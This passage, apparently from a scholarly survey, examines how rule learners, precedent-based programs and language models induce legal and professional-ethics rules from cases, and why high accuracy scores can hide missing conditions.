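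Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, tried this on the same benefit. Bench-Capon was a co-author, but he did not tell the others the rule. They used CN2, a program that finds if-then rules one at a time, much as Rivest's procedure builds a decision list. From 1,680 cases, CN2 learned to refuse a claimant who meets any of these descriptions:

- has more than £2,900 in capital;
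- is 59 or younger;
- is absent from the country;
- is not the patient's spouse;
- missed the contributions for both year 2 and year 4;
- is over 89.

These six rules were 99 per cent accurate on both the training cases and 720 others. But they omit distance, cover only one of the ten pairs of missed years, and wrongly treat men of 60 to 64 as pensioners.

Three kinds of learner reached about 99 per cent accuracy on this benefit, but with different conditions missing. Most of the networks left out age and distance, HeRO left out the contributions, and CN2 left out distance and most of the contributions. Explicit rules are no better protected against missing conditions, because the program still chooses them by how well they fit the cases.

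Several readable rules can also fit the same real decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) collects the simple decision trees that best fit each judge's bail decisions. Each collection, called a Rashomon set, resembles a version space whose members may get some cases wrong. The trees in a set perform about equally well but differ from one another, so anyone shown just one could easily take it for the judge's actual reasoning.

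Readability does help with the rule about people over 89. An official who read it would wonder why a benefit for pensioners should stop at 90, and could delete it. The missing distance condition is much harder to spot, because nothing in the six rules would alert a reader who didn't already know that distance matters.

### Attaching reasons to cases

To remedy this, Možina and colleagues had an expert explain a few of the verdicts. They illustrate the method with three credit applications. Mrs Brown is rich and blond, Miss White pays regularly and is blond, and Mr Grey has grey hair, is not rich and does not pay regularly. The bank manager approves the two women and refuses Mr Grey, so "approve blond customers" fits all three decisions. If the manager adds that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich, the program must find a rule for her whose conditions include "rich".

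The reason applies only to Mrs Brown, so the manager does not have to know whether every rich customer should get credit. That makes the reason much easier to supply than a general rule, and legal decisions often come with reasons anyway. But the requirement does not keep out irrelevant conditions, since "Approve customers who are rich and blond" would also satisfy it.

The extended program, ABCN2, also helps choose which cases need explaining. It repeatedly learns from part of the training data and is tested on the rest. The expert then explains the case it misclassifies most often. In the benefit experiment, the expert explained six cases this way. The rule about people over 89 disappeared after the second explanation, and by the sixth the program had rules for both in-patients and out-patients, with a distance threshold of 735 instead of the 750 used in that dataset. The final 11 rules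 misclassified one of the 720 test cases.

The final rules are still wrong about the contributions. Missing any two years is enough for a refusal, but the expert's first reason was that a claimant had missed years 1, 4 and 5, and the program had to include all three in its rule for that claimant. Three of the final rules each require three particular missed years, and only two require just a pair. For a claimant who missed exactly two years and otherwise qualifies, the rules therefore give the wrong answer for eight of the ten possible pairs.

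The rules also leave out the person's sex. Možina and colleagues explain that every man of 60 to 64 in the data failed some other condition as well, so the program could classify all of them correctly without using sex. Because it made no errors on these men, the expert never had to explain one of their cases. The procedure finds only the gaps that cause errors on the recorded cases.

Even people who know the true rule can miss such gaps. In their 2023 paper, Steging and colleagues call the inaccurate distance threshold "the only blemish on the rules", but the printed list also lacks the age difference for men and most of the pairs of missed years.

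Reasons also made the program more resistant to mistaken verdicts. Možina and colleagues replaced some of the training verdicts with random ones, while keeping the six explained cases correct. With a fifth of the verdicts replaced, ABCN2 was 92.0 per cent accurate and CN2 88.7 per cent. This resistance is useful for this kind of decision, since a British parliamentary committee had found an error rate of 50 per cent for one disability benefit. But the comparison measures only accuracy, so it does not show which conditions the program still learned when verdicts were replaced.

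The evidence for the method as a whole is limited. In his doctoral dissertation, Možina reports that ABCN2 performed best in every experiment, but that there were too few experiments for a valid statistical test because each one takes up experts' time.

### Recent tests of rationales

Researchers still often rely on high scores instead of checking whether a program has learned the right conditions. In 2025, Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues used the tort and benefit cases to test ABALearn, a program that learns rules with exceptions (*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*). They had a language model write each case as a short story and trained another program to recover the features from the text. ABALearn's rules scored well when it received the correct features. However, F1 and the other similar scores measured the verdicts, and rules can score well on these while missing a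 condition, as they did on accuracy in 1993.

Vasileiadis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are often too long to follow. One exception in the tort rules has eight conditions, although the whole law needs only ten features. The rule in their short worked example is easy to read but wrong, because it requires somebody who breaches a protective statutory duty to repair the damage unless the breach caused it. This reverses the role of causation, probably because the illustration swaps the verdicts of its two cases. They then apply the rule to a new case and conclude that there is no duty to repair, although an earlier case in the paper has identical features and the label "duty".

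A lawyer would reject that rule as soon as they read it, but someone who knew nothing about liability would have no reason to object. Nobody could find such a fault by reading the connection strengths of a neural network.

Real judgments have no known rule to check against, so researchers have to rely on experts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (January 2026) examines programs that pick out the passages supposed to explain a predicted outcome at the European Court of Human Rights. One lawyer marked the relevant passages in ten cases. A second then judged whether they supported a finding of a violation, and whether they were sufficient for one. Asking about sufficiency could have exposed the problem with CN2's six rules, because each of the five correct rules supports a refusal but the list is not sufficient to decide who should get the benefit.

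Other researchers grade the reasons that language models give. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three senior law students compared each step of the models' written reasoning with the court's assessment, separately from the verdict. This method catches bad arguments for correct verdicts, but it cannot show that the written argument produced the verdict, since a model might give the same verdict without the fact the argument relies on. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2026) instead give models problems whose correct answers follow from formal definitions, and describe the models' reasoning as brittle.

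A professional body could test whether a program has learned a single condition without knowing the whole rule. If a committee is sure that payment matters, it can take a case the program classifies as a violation, in which someone received an undisclosed payment for a public statement, and delete the payment from the record. If the verdict stays the same, the program has not learned that condition. The committee can repeat this for every condition its members can name, but it cannot test for one that none of them has thought of.

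## Deciding from precedents without a general rule

A learned rule replaces the cases behind it, so anyone who sees only the rule cannot recover a condition it leaves out. Common-law courts keep the old cases. In a new dispute, each side cites similar decisions in its favour and explains away those against it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built programs that argue this way since the 1980s, and they have also worked out how far a set of precedents alone can determine the outcome of a new case.

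### Likeness in trade-secret cases

Everyday similarity is a poor guide to legal similarity. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile, because all of them were dangerous but didn't look it. A program that compared the raw facts of these cases would find almost nothing in common. Somebody therefore has to describe the cases in terms general enough to capture the similarity, and Stone's analysis of the snail case showed how many different descriptions they could choose.

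HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, describes cases by dimensions. A dimension is a legally relevant aspect of a case, and it runs from a point that entirely favours one side to a point that entirely favours the other. HYPO deals with American trade-secret law, which protects a company against misuse of valuable information that it made reasonable efforts to keep secret. One of its 13 dimensions is the number of people to whom the claimant disclosed the secret. Another ranks security measures on eight points, from minimal measures to non-disclosure agreements with employees. A few dimensions have only one point. For example, a bribe by the defendant helps the claimant, but its absence doesn't help the defendant.

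Rissland and Ashley wanted HYPO to model how lawyers argue, and its 33 cases were far too few for statistical methods anyway. The program builds an argument in three steps. First, one side cites the most similar precedent decided in its favour. The other side then distinguishes that precedent, by pointing to differences that matter, and cites counterexamples, which are precedents at least as similar with the opposite outcome. Finally, the first side distinguishes the counterexamples, stresses its strengths and looks for further precedents to show that its weaknesses are not fatal.

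Bench-Capon illustrates this with *USM Corp v Marson Fastener Corp* (1979), a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets. The claimant cites *Space Aero v Darling*, which an earlier claimant won and which shares three dimensions with the new case. The defendant answers that USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, unlike the claimant in *Space Aero*, and cites two cases that defendants won, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*. *Automated Systems* shares only two dimensions, but it is still a valid counterexample under the "most on point" standard. At least one of those two is not among the three that *Space Aero* shares, so neither set includes the other.

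### From dimensions to factors

After HYPO, Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaces HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, each either present or absent in a case. Athakravi and colleagues call any yes-or-no feature a factor, but a CATO factor always favours the same side. Thirteen favour the claimant and 13 the defendant. People used these factors to describe 148 cases.

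Factors are easier to compare than positions on a scale, but each one hides a decision about where to draw a line. CATO's factor for security measures covers every point on HYPO's dimension except the one most favourable to the defendant. A firm with little more than a locked door may therefore receive the same factor as one that makes every employee sign a non-disclosure agreement. The two sides can argue about how much security is enough when they use HYPO's dimensions, but with CATO's factors, as Bench-Capon observes, the analyst who describes the case has already decided. Two analysts may well disagree, as raters do about other vague predicates.

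Suppose a claimant cites a precedent that an earlier claimant won. Two kinds of difference help the defendant: the new case lacks a factor that favoured the earlier claimant, or it has a factor favouring the defendant that the precedent lacked. An extra factor for the claimant, or a missing factor for the defendant, only strengthens the new claim, so students learn not to rely on those differences when arguing for the defendant.

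CATO also groups factors under more abstract ones, which lets one side downplay a difference between cases. If the earlier claimant had a unique product and the new claimant does not, the new claimant can reply that the secret gave the defendant a competitive advantage, because both factors bear on whether the information was valuable. If nothing in the new case bears on the information's value, the defendant can emphasise the difference.

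A counterexample can support a stronger argument than the case it is cited against. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes a defendant who cites *Yokana* to argue that a claim fails because anyone could have reverse-engineered the information. The claimant replies with *American Precision*. Reverse engineering was also possible in that case, but the defendant knew that the information was confidential, and the claimant won. In the formal model used in the handbook, the argument from *Yokana* is only presumptive, while the argument from both factors in *American Precision* is conclusive.

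### How much one precedent settles

Skilled lawyers can find an argument against following almost any precedent, so a theory of precedent has to separate the cases a court must follow from those it may distinguish. The philosopher John Horty proposed two formal models for doing this in 2011.

The result model relies on a fortiori reasoning, which means that if a claim succeeded once, a claim that is at least as strong in every respect must succeed too. Let P(c) be the claimant's factors in a case c and D(c) the defendant's. A precedent p that the claimant won forces a win for the claimant in a new case n if

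P(p) ⊆ P(n) and D(n) ⊆ D(p)

For a precedent that the claimant won to apply, the new case must contain every factor that favoured the claimant in the precedent, and no factor favouring the defendant that the precedent lacked. If the defendant won the precedent, the two sides' roles are reversed.

Suppose the only precedent has three of CATO's factors. The claimant took security measures and had a unique product, but disclosed information during negotiations with the defendant. The claimant won. Under the result model, the court must find for a new claimant who has security measures and a unique product and disclosed nothing. If the new case has only security measures and disclosure, the court may find for either side, because the first claimant might have lost without the unique product.

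Horty's reason model also uses the court's stated reason, which serves as the ratio decidendi. The reason is a set R of the winner's factors that the court held to be sufficient for its decision. If the claimant won, R outweighs D(p), the defendant's factors in the precedent p, and any set of claimant's factors that contains R outweighs any subset of D(p). Under the constraint as defined in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a court may make a new decision only if the whole collection of cases stays consistent, meaning that no two sets of factors each outweigh the other.

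If the earlier court gave the security measures alone as its reason, its decision implies that security outweighs disclosure. The claimant must then win the case with only those two factors, because a decision for the defendant would imply the reverse. If the court had relied on security and the unique product together, either side could win that case, as under the result model.

The reason is still not a strict rule. The legal theorist Larry Alexander had defended a "rule model", in which later courts must apply a precedent's rule and cannot distinguish it. The table compares the three models for a court that gave the security measures as its reason.

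| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, unique product | claimant | claimant | claimant |
| Security, disclosure | open | claimant | claimant |
| Security, disclosure, possible reverse engineering | open | open | claimant |
| Unique product, disclosure | open | open | rule does not apply |

In the third row, the precedent does not settle whether security also outweighs disclosure and reverse engineering combined. The court may find for the defendant, but it cannot give the disclosure alone as its reason, because that reason would contradict the precedent. If it finds for the claimant on the ground of security, as the earlier court did, then security outweighs both of the defendant's factors combined, and later courts are no longer free to decide otherwise. Horty and Bench-Capon described this effect in 2012, and *Monotonicity and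 Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) quotes their conclusion that "simply following a precedent rule can lead to a change in the law". It adds that following the rule never reverses an outcome that earlier cases had fixed.

Under both models, a precedent settles few new cases. CATO's factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. The precedent settles 4,096 of them under the result model and 8,192 under the reason model, so even 148 precedents of the same size would settle less than 2 per cent. Many combinations could never occur, such as one in which the claimant both took security measures and took none. But Bench-Capon thinks settling every conflict between sets of factors would probably require more cases than courts have ever decided.

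The reason model also needs somebody to identify the reason for each decision. Horty does not specify how to do this, so the old dispute about how broadly to read a decision remains, although the list of factors now limits the possible answers. If a case has a verdict but no opinion, only the result model applies.

### Engineers who ask what their code requires

Some professional bodies publish reasoned opinions much as courts do. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States has a Board of Ethical Review, whose work contributed to the society's code. The board answers questions about particular situations, citing the provisions of the code it applies and often its own earlier opinions.

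Bruce McLaren, who worked with Ashley, built two programs that reason about ethics from cases. His article *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* explains that he didn't use formal deduction because ethical principles are too abstract for it and philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best.

His first program, Truth-Teller, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one pair, a manager considers telling a pushy colleague that a formula allocates time on the test equipment, when the manager allocates it herself. In the other dilemma, a volunteer mentor considers telling a teenager that a voluntary essay contest is compulsory. A person enters the reasons for and against honesty in each case. The program matches the reasons and points out which ones the cases share and which ones distinguish them, such as whether the lie would serve the liar or the person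 deceived.

McLaren and Ashley had five professional ethicists grade 20 of these comparisons from 1 to 10, as they would grade a student's short answer. The average marks for reasonableness, intelligence and accuracy were all around 6. Two comparisons written by people scored higher. The grades show that the program could usually identify relevant similarities. It was not built to reach a verdict, so the grades do not measure whether it could.

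McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, uses the engineering board's opinions. In a case the board decided in 1990, tenants had sued their building's owner over defects. The owner's lawyer hired an engineer, who found structural faults that endangered the tenants. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential, and he did. The code requires engineers both to protect clients' information and to hold public safety paramount. The board concluded that he should have told the tenants and the authorities. Its opinion makes "public safety" more definite by applying it to a hidden danger to the people in a building, and it shows which duty prevails on those facts.

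The program SIROCCO stores each case as a sequence of events and records which of them the board relied on when it applied a provision. Given a new case, it finds stored cases with a similar sequence of events and suggests provisions and past opinions that may be relevant. McLaren developed it on 184 cases and tested it on 58 others by comparing its suggestions with the provisions and opinions the board had cited. SIROCCO did better than both a full-text search program and a version of itself without the links between provisions and events.

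The second comparison is more informative because it isolates what the board's reasoning adds to the facts alone. But it tests only whether a suggestion is relevant. A program could retrieve both confidentiality and public safety for the engineer's case and still give no guidance on which should take priority. McLaren deliberately left that decision to people.

Professional bodies now have more material for such programs. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) used language models to survey 387 disciplinary cases decided by Quebec's professional order of engineers between 2010 and 2024, including which articles of the code were involved. That is about twice as many cases as McLaren had for development. Somebody would still have to identify the factors in each case and decide which side each factor favours before a program could use the cases as precedents.

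### Open cases and induced rules

The sale-of-goods example shows the advantage of leaving cases open. The rules that Athakravi and colleagues computed decide all 32 combinations of factors. The result model requires each factor to favour one side. Damage favours the buyer, and timely delivery, repairable damage, a repair period and a timely repair presumably favour the seller. With these assignments, the three judgments settle 11 of the combinations and leave 21 open.

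One of the open combinations is the disputed fourth case, in which no repair came in time and the induced rules favoured the buyer. The induced rules also oddly favoured the seller when damaged goods arrived late, which the result model corrects. The buyer must win that case, because a buyer won when damaged goods arrived on time, and late delivery only weakens the seller's position.

The second improvement comes entirely from the sides that a person assigned to the factors. In Mitchell's version-space terms, the result model starts with every rule that respects those sides, meaning that an extra factor for one party never makes that party lose. If the precedents are consistent, the model settles exactly the cases on which all the rules that fit the precedents agree. Like any learner, it has a bias, but people who know the subject can state and check this one.

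The model is less helpful with factors that nobody has listed, so under a precedent against undisclosed payments, the committee would also have to condemn the shouted warning about the balcony. Once someone notices the emergency and records it as a factor in the architect's favour, the precedent no longer applies and the committee is free to decide. Nobody has to relearn a rule first, which is an advantage over ILP.

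The contrast with rules is also smaller than it looks, since a set of precedents can itself take the form of rules. In 1998, Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed how to turn each precedent into three. For the trade-secret precedent they would be:

r1: claimant ← security, uniqueProduct

r2: defendant ← disclosure

r3: r1 prevails over r2

The first two rules contain all the factors on each side, and the third records who won. The result resembles Johnston and Governatori's ranked rules, but each ranking comes from a particular case instead of a search for the smallest theory. Prakken and Sartor also allowed a party to extend a rule to new cases by dropping one of its conditions. Bench-Capon points out that nothing justifies that step until a judge accepts it.

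Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus compared these approaches directly with a rule learner, using 184 trade secret cases that people had already described by factors. A version of HYPO adapted for prediction gave no answer in 50 cases but was right in 93 per cent of the others. A version of CATO was right in 77 per cent of all cases and abstained in 22 cases. A program that learned rules from the cases was right in 88 per cent. The best program, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), was right in 91.8 per cent and abstained once.

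IBP combines rules with past cases. Its top layer comes from a standard summary of American law. Under these rules, the claimant must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it, and each of these requirements breaks down into further issues. IBP uses past cases only to decide issues on which the factors conflict. A professional code could supply a similar top layer. But IBP's accuracy, like that of the other programs in the test, depends on people supplying the factors.

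People can also write the whole structure by hand. Theseider Dupré's *Explainable Answer Set Programming for Legal Decision Support* discusses a program that other researchers built for the right to a fair trial, mainly from the European Court of Human Rights' guidance. It correctly predicted 97 per cent of outcomes, compared with 70 to 85 per cent for machine learning. The gap is weak evidence about whether rules or cases are better, because the hand-built program receives factors that somebody has already established, while at least some of the machine-learning programs had to work from the text of judgments. Theseider Dupré's version in answer set programming can also leave unknown factors open and report whether the outcome is the same either way.

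Some evidence suggests that keeping every case separate isn't ideal. Blass (2018), in *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that answers moral dilemmas by analogy with resolved ones. An added component merges similar cases into generalisations that record how often each fact occurred. The program's judgements were more like people's when it used these generalisations than when it used individual cases. This suggests that the best level of detail may lie between a single case and a general rule, although the program was compared with ordinary people, who may not judge as an ethics board would.

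### Precedents that contradict one another

A fortiori reasoning works only if the precedents are consistent. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the cases in several datasets are consistent. They used a version of the result model that allows scales as well as yes-or-no factors. For example, if the court has classified a 30-year-old with five prior offences as likely to reoffend, it must classify a 24-year-old with ten the same way, assuming that youth and prior offences both increase the risk. A case is inconsistent if another case forces the opposite outcome.

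They also counted landmarks, the cases whose outcome no other case forces. The landmarks alone settle everything that the full collection settles, so they summarise it much as a short rule set would. The table shows four of the datasets, for which logistic regression, a standard statistical method, determined the direction of each feature.

| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
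| Reoffending within two years | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| Risk of reoffending, labelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |
| Dutch law on damages | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Bench-Capon's hospital-visiting benefit | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |

The first dataset comes from an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess defendants. Its labels record whether people reoffended, rather than verdicts. One 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences did not reoffend, and his case contradicts those of 1,765 people who did. The case of a 49-year-old woman who reoffended despite having no prior offences contradicts 2,296 others. As van Woerkom and colleagues point out, people don't follow precedent when they reoffend or refrain from it. When they relabelled a simplified version of the data using a simple rule about age and prior offences, every case was consistent.

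The low figure therefore does not show that real judges ignore precedent. The measure is so sensitive that a single mistaken verdict in a disciplinary record could make hundreds of sound ones count as inconsistent. A committee would learn more by finding the smallest number of verdicts it would have to set aside to make the rest consistent.

The benefit data are inconsistent for a different reason. A short distance favours a claimant whose spouse is an in-patient, but a long distance favours one whose spouse is an out-patient, so no fixed direction for distance fits both. In a reduced version with only age, sex, distance and patient type, the refusal of one claimant conflicts with every award. After van Woerkom and colleagues removed sex, distance and patient type from the full data, all 96,348 remaining cases were consistent.

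Particularists argue that the same consideration can count for one act and against another. The result model rules this out by assumption. In an example from Prakken and Sartor, repeated by Van Woerkom and colleagues, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. A designer can avoid this problem by combining features into one factor, such as "at the right distance for this type of patient", but must already know how the features interact.

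The high consistency figure for Dutch law depends on giving one factor the wrong direction, much as a program can predict well with the wrong conditions. Breaching a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, so a lawyer would count it in favour of a duty to repair the damage. But among the 1,024 possible cases, only 42 with such a breach lead to a duty to repair, compared with 70 without one, because a breach doesn't count if the statute was meant to prevent some other kind of harm. A statistical method will therefore treat the breach as favouring the defendant. With that direction, 14 cases are inconsistent and there are 18 landmarks, exactly as in the published results. With the lawyer's direction, 70 cases would be inconsistent and consistency would fall to about 93 per cent.

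None of these datasets consists of real judges' verdicts, so we still don't know how consistent a professional body's decisions would be. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), develops the theory further and again uses COMPAS as a case study. A system that helps the Dutch national police classify web shops already uses the model and keeps a person involved in the decision.

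When real precedents conflict, the model requires both outcomes. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a court found for the defendant although the claimant's position was stronger than in an earlier case that the claimant had won. A third case then has to go to the claimant because of the first decision and to the defendant because of the second. The paper's logic adds the date of each decision and the rank of the court, which can settle the conflict. The Italian rulings on neck pain show that date and rank can support opposite outcomes. An ethics board usually has no higher court above it, so only the date can settle a conflict between its opinions, and the later opinion may be the mistaken one.

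## Language models that induce rules from case texts

Rule learners and precedent programs both need somebody to describe each case using a list of factors. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can read the judgment itself and write a rule in ordinary prose. If a disciplinary opinion mentions that an architect was shouting about a falling balcony, the model can write the exception "unless the statement warns people of a danger", even though no designer listed "emergency" as a factor.

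The drawback of a prose rule is that its meaning depends on who reads it. Two people, or two language models, can disagree about whether a lecture on fire safety "warns people of a danger". Anyone who runs the logical clause about public, paid and undisclosed statements on the same recorded facts gets the same verdict.

### How far readers differ

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of disagreement in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from the principles the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five other language models then judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

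These figures make the disagreement look greater than it is, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count as a disagreement. If each model independently departed from a common answer in only 13 per cent of conversations, all five would agree in about half. But on two of the rules, the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations. On the same assumption, each model would have to depart from the common answer about a third of the time to produce that result. One of those two rules requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

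Some of the disagreement is probably about how to treat missing information. A reply that contains a recipe does not mention humanity's benefit, and the rule does not specify whether that is a violation. The care robot faced a similar gap when a resident's record did not mention diabetes. Negation as failure fills such gaps by a fixed convention, which may be a bad one, while readers of a prose rule must each decide how to fill them.

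For the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues also told the models how to interpret the text, for example narrowly or in the light of its purpose. Most of these instructions reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few did. Greater agreement does not mean better verdicts, because readers who all take a ban on vehicles in a park literally will agree to keep an ambulance out.

### Rules from Chinese judgments

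In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can find the rules behind a group of court judgments. They collected more than nine million Chinese civil and criminal judgments and grouped those that cite exactly the same provisions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 divided each judgment into facts, litigation process, legal analysis and result. It also removed names, article numbers and charges, for example by replacing "theft" with "caused property loss to others".

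Each set contains 5 to 10 judgments. DeepSeek-R1 extracted the rules for 5,121 sets, of which 4,552 are for training. Three graduate law students wrote the rules for another 216 sets, which serve as the main test. A rule has three parts: the condition under which it applies, what a person may, must or must not do, and the legal consequence.

The rules are either explicit or implicit. An explicit rule restates part of the cited statutes and must apply to every case in the set. An implicit rule comes from the courts' practice and must apply to more than half of the cases. For a set about arson, one explicit rule forbids endangering the public by fire or explosion, with a penalty of three to ten years in prison. One implicit rule is that an offender who surrenders and confesses gets a sentence 20 to 40 per cent shorter.

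Those percentages seem very hard to infer from ten or fewer judgments, because a court that reports only the final sentence does not say what it would have been without the confession. Whoever wrote the rule probably knew the figures from sentencing guidelines.

Fan and colleagues also treat the tendency of Chinese criminal courts to punish men more harshly than women for comparable offences as an implicit rule. This may describe the sentences accurately, but no judge could cite it as a justification in the way that Hart's adult chess player could cite the rules of chess. A professional body would want to know about such a pattern in its own decisions so that it could end it. A program that lists this pattern beside the reduction for confessing does not separate what judges do from what they think they ought to do.

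### Scores and the induction loop

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, decided whether each induced rule was logically equivalent to one of the law students' rules. People checked 114 of these decisions and agreed with about 97 per cent. Recall is the share of the students' rules that a model found, precision is the share of the model's rules that matched one of theirs, and F1 combines the two.

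The simplest method was to prompt a model directly for the rules. The second was to tell it to reason step by step first. The third was a loop called SILVER, in which the model proposes rules, checks each one against the cases, and keeps those that apply to more than half. It then looks for rules not yet on the list, and repeats the process until no new rule passes or it reaches a set number of rounds. SILVER drops a rule that fails the check, whereas the incremental learner ILED would try to repair it by adding a condition.

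| Model | Method | Explicit rules found | Implicit rules found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | direct | 56% | 28% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | step by step | 42% | 14% | 81% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | direct | 75% | 43% | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | direct | 73% | 38% | 61% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SILVER | 88% | 44% | 62% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | direct | 66% | 48% | 63% | 61% |
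| DeepSeek-V3 | SILVER | 85% | 65% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | direct | 25% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | direct, after training | 84% | 51% | 70% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | direct | 49% | 21% | 45% | 41% |
| Ministral 8B | direct, after training | 83% | 58% | 72% | 73% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found about 531 of the 711 explicit rules and 181 of the 421 implicit ones. About 290 of the roughly 1,000 rules it wrote matched nothing on the students' lists. Step-by-step reasoning led GPT-4o to write fewer wrong rules but also to miss more of the right ones. SILVER mostly improved recall.

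The law students did not fully agree with one another either. In a trial on 20 sets, Fan and colleagues compared the students' lists by dividing the number of rules two students shared by the number that either wrote. This ratio was 0.87 to 0.90 for explicit rules and 0.55 to 0.57 for implicit ones. If two lists are equally long, each therefore contains about 94 per cent of the other's explicit rules but only about 72 per cent of its implicit ones. DeepSeek-V3's 65 per cent with SILVER is thus not far below what a second law student would find, although 43 per cent of the rules it wrote counted as wrong. Some of those may have been reasonable rules that the students left out.

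These models all date from early 2025 or before. Current ones would probably score higher, but they would still be tested on the same rules.

### Where the exceptions go

The test leaves out much of what makes professional rules difficult. Fan and colleagues leave defeasible rules for future work. They also require a rule to apply to more than half of a set, which removes rare exceptions. In a set of ten judgments, an exception would have to occur in at least six. If one architect in ten was acquitted because she was warning people of a danger, a model that included this exception in its rules would lose points.

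Grouping the judgments by the provisions they cite has a similar effect. A court that acquits someone because of self-defence will usually also cite the self-defence provision, which puts the judgment in a different set. A model can find the exception there as a separate rule, but nothing connects that rule to the one it overrides. By contrast, in the rules that Athakravi and colleagues computed for the sale of goods, each exception appears in the rule it limits.

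The grouping also leaves the model with few negative examples, since most of the judgments in a set apply the same rule to similar facts. Without negative examples, the ILP chatbot began with the rule that every answer is unethical. A language model avoids such absurd results because its earlier training already reflects roughly how broad legal rules tend to be. But the breadth of its rules then comes more from that training than from the judgments, and Fan and colleagues report over-generalisation as a persistent fault.

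### Learning from the cases or recalling the law?

A model trained on the Chinese codes can recognise the statute behind a set of judgments, even with the charge removed, and reproduce it from memory. Fan and colleagues accept that this may help explain why models find more explicit rules than implicit ones, but argue that the task requires a model to combine several cases and that the implicit rules do not appear in that form in any training text. The second point is doubtful for the rule about confessions, since the prompt that produced the training labels gives almost the same rule as an example and describes the lighter punishment as "according to law".

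The judgments also contain the courts' legal analysis. This gives a language model an advantage over the ILP programs, which mostly receive facts and verdicts without reasons. But if each court explains that it reduced the sentence because the offender confessed, the model only has to summarise what the judges wrote. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a model could find a rule that the judges followed but never stated.

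After training, a model with three billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, overtook Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but part of the gain has little to do with law. Before training, the small Llama model's rules for the arson set concerned careless driving, paying taxes and theft. Fan and colleagues call these rules hallucinations, but all three are examples from the prompt, so the model was copying its instructions. After training, it wrote rules about arson, surrender and compensation. It still got the main penalty wrong, giving up to three years in prison, with three to ten years only for serious cases.

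Training also taught the models what kind of rule to list. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training labels, and the law students' guidelines were based on the prompts it received. The training and test sets draw on the same four codes, so the training data probably included many of the test's explicit rules. In a spot check of 100 training sets, about 94 per cent of the explicit rules and 95 per cent of the implicit ones applied as they should. The labels were therefore mostly accurate, but a rule can apply to a case without being the reason for the verdict.

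Two further experiments would help show how much the models learn from the cases. One would give a trained model only the general topic of a set of cases, such as arson, and count how many rules it still finds. The other would use judgments under an invented statute, much as Bench-Capon did with his hospital-visiting benefit, so that the model could not recall the law.

### Written principles from preferences

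Some of the same problems arise when the verdicts are comparisons. Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same question, and these choices usually come without reasons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reasons as a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution. Their method reverses Constitutional AI, in which people write the principles and a language model uses them to judge answers.

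Their program has a language model propose principles that would explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to the recorded pairs, and the program keeps those that predict the choices best. The aim is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that gives the highest value of

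agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o is the set of people's original choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices that language model M makes when it follows c. The formula includes M, so a constitution is the best one only for a particular reader.

In one experiment, how well a learned constitution worked depended on the model applying it. Findeis and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had compared and reversed all the labels, so that models could not succeed simply because they already shared most people's preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one learned from 65 other pairs. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

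The 66 per cent agreement shows that the principles changed GPT-4o's choices, but not that they captured people's reasons in any detail. Reversing all of GPT-4o's original choices would have matched 73 per cent of the labels. The single instruction "Choose the worse answer" may therefore be a better constitution for these data than a list of more specific principles.

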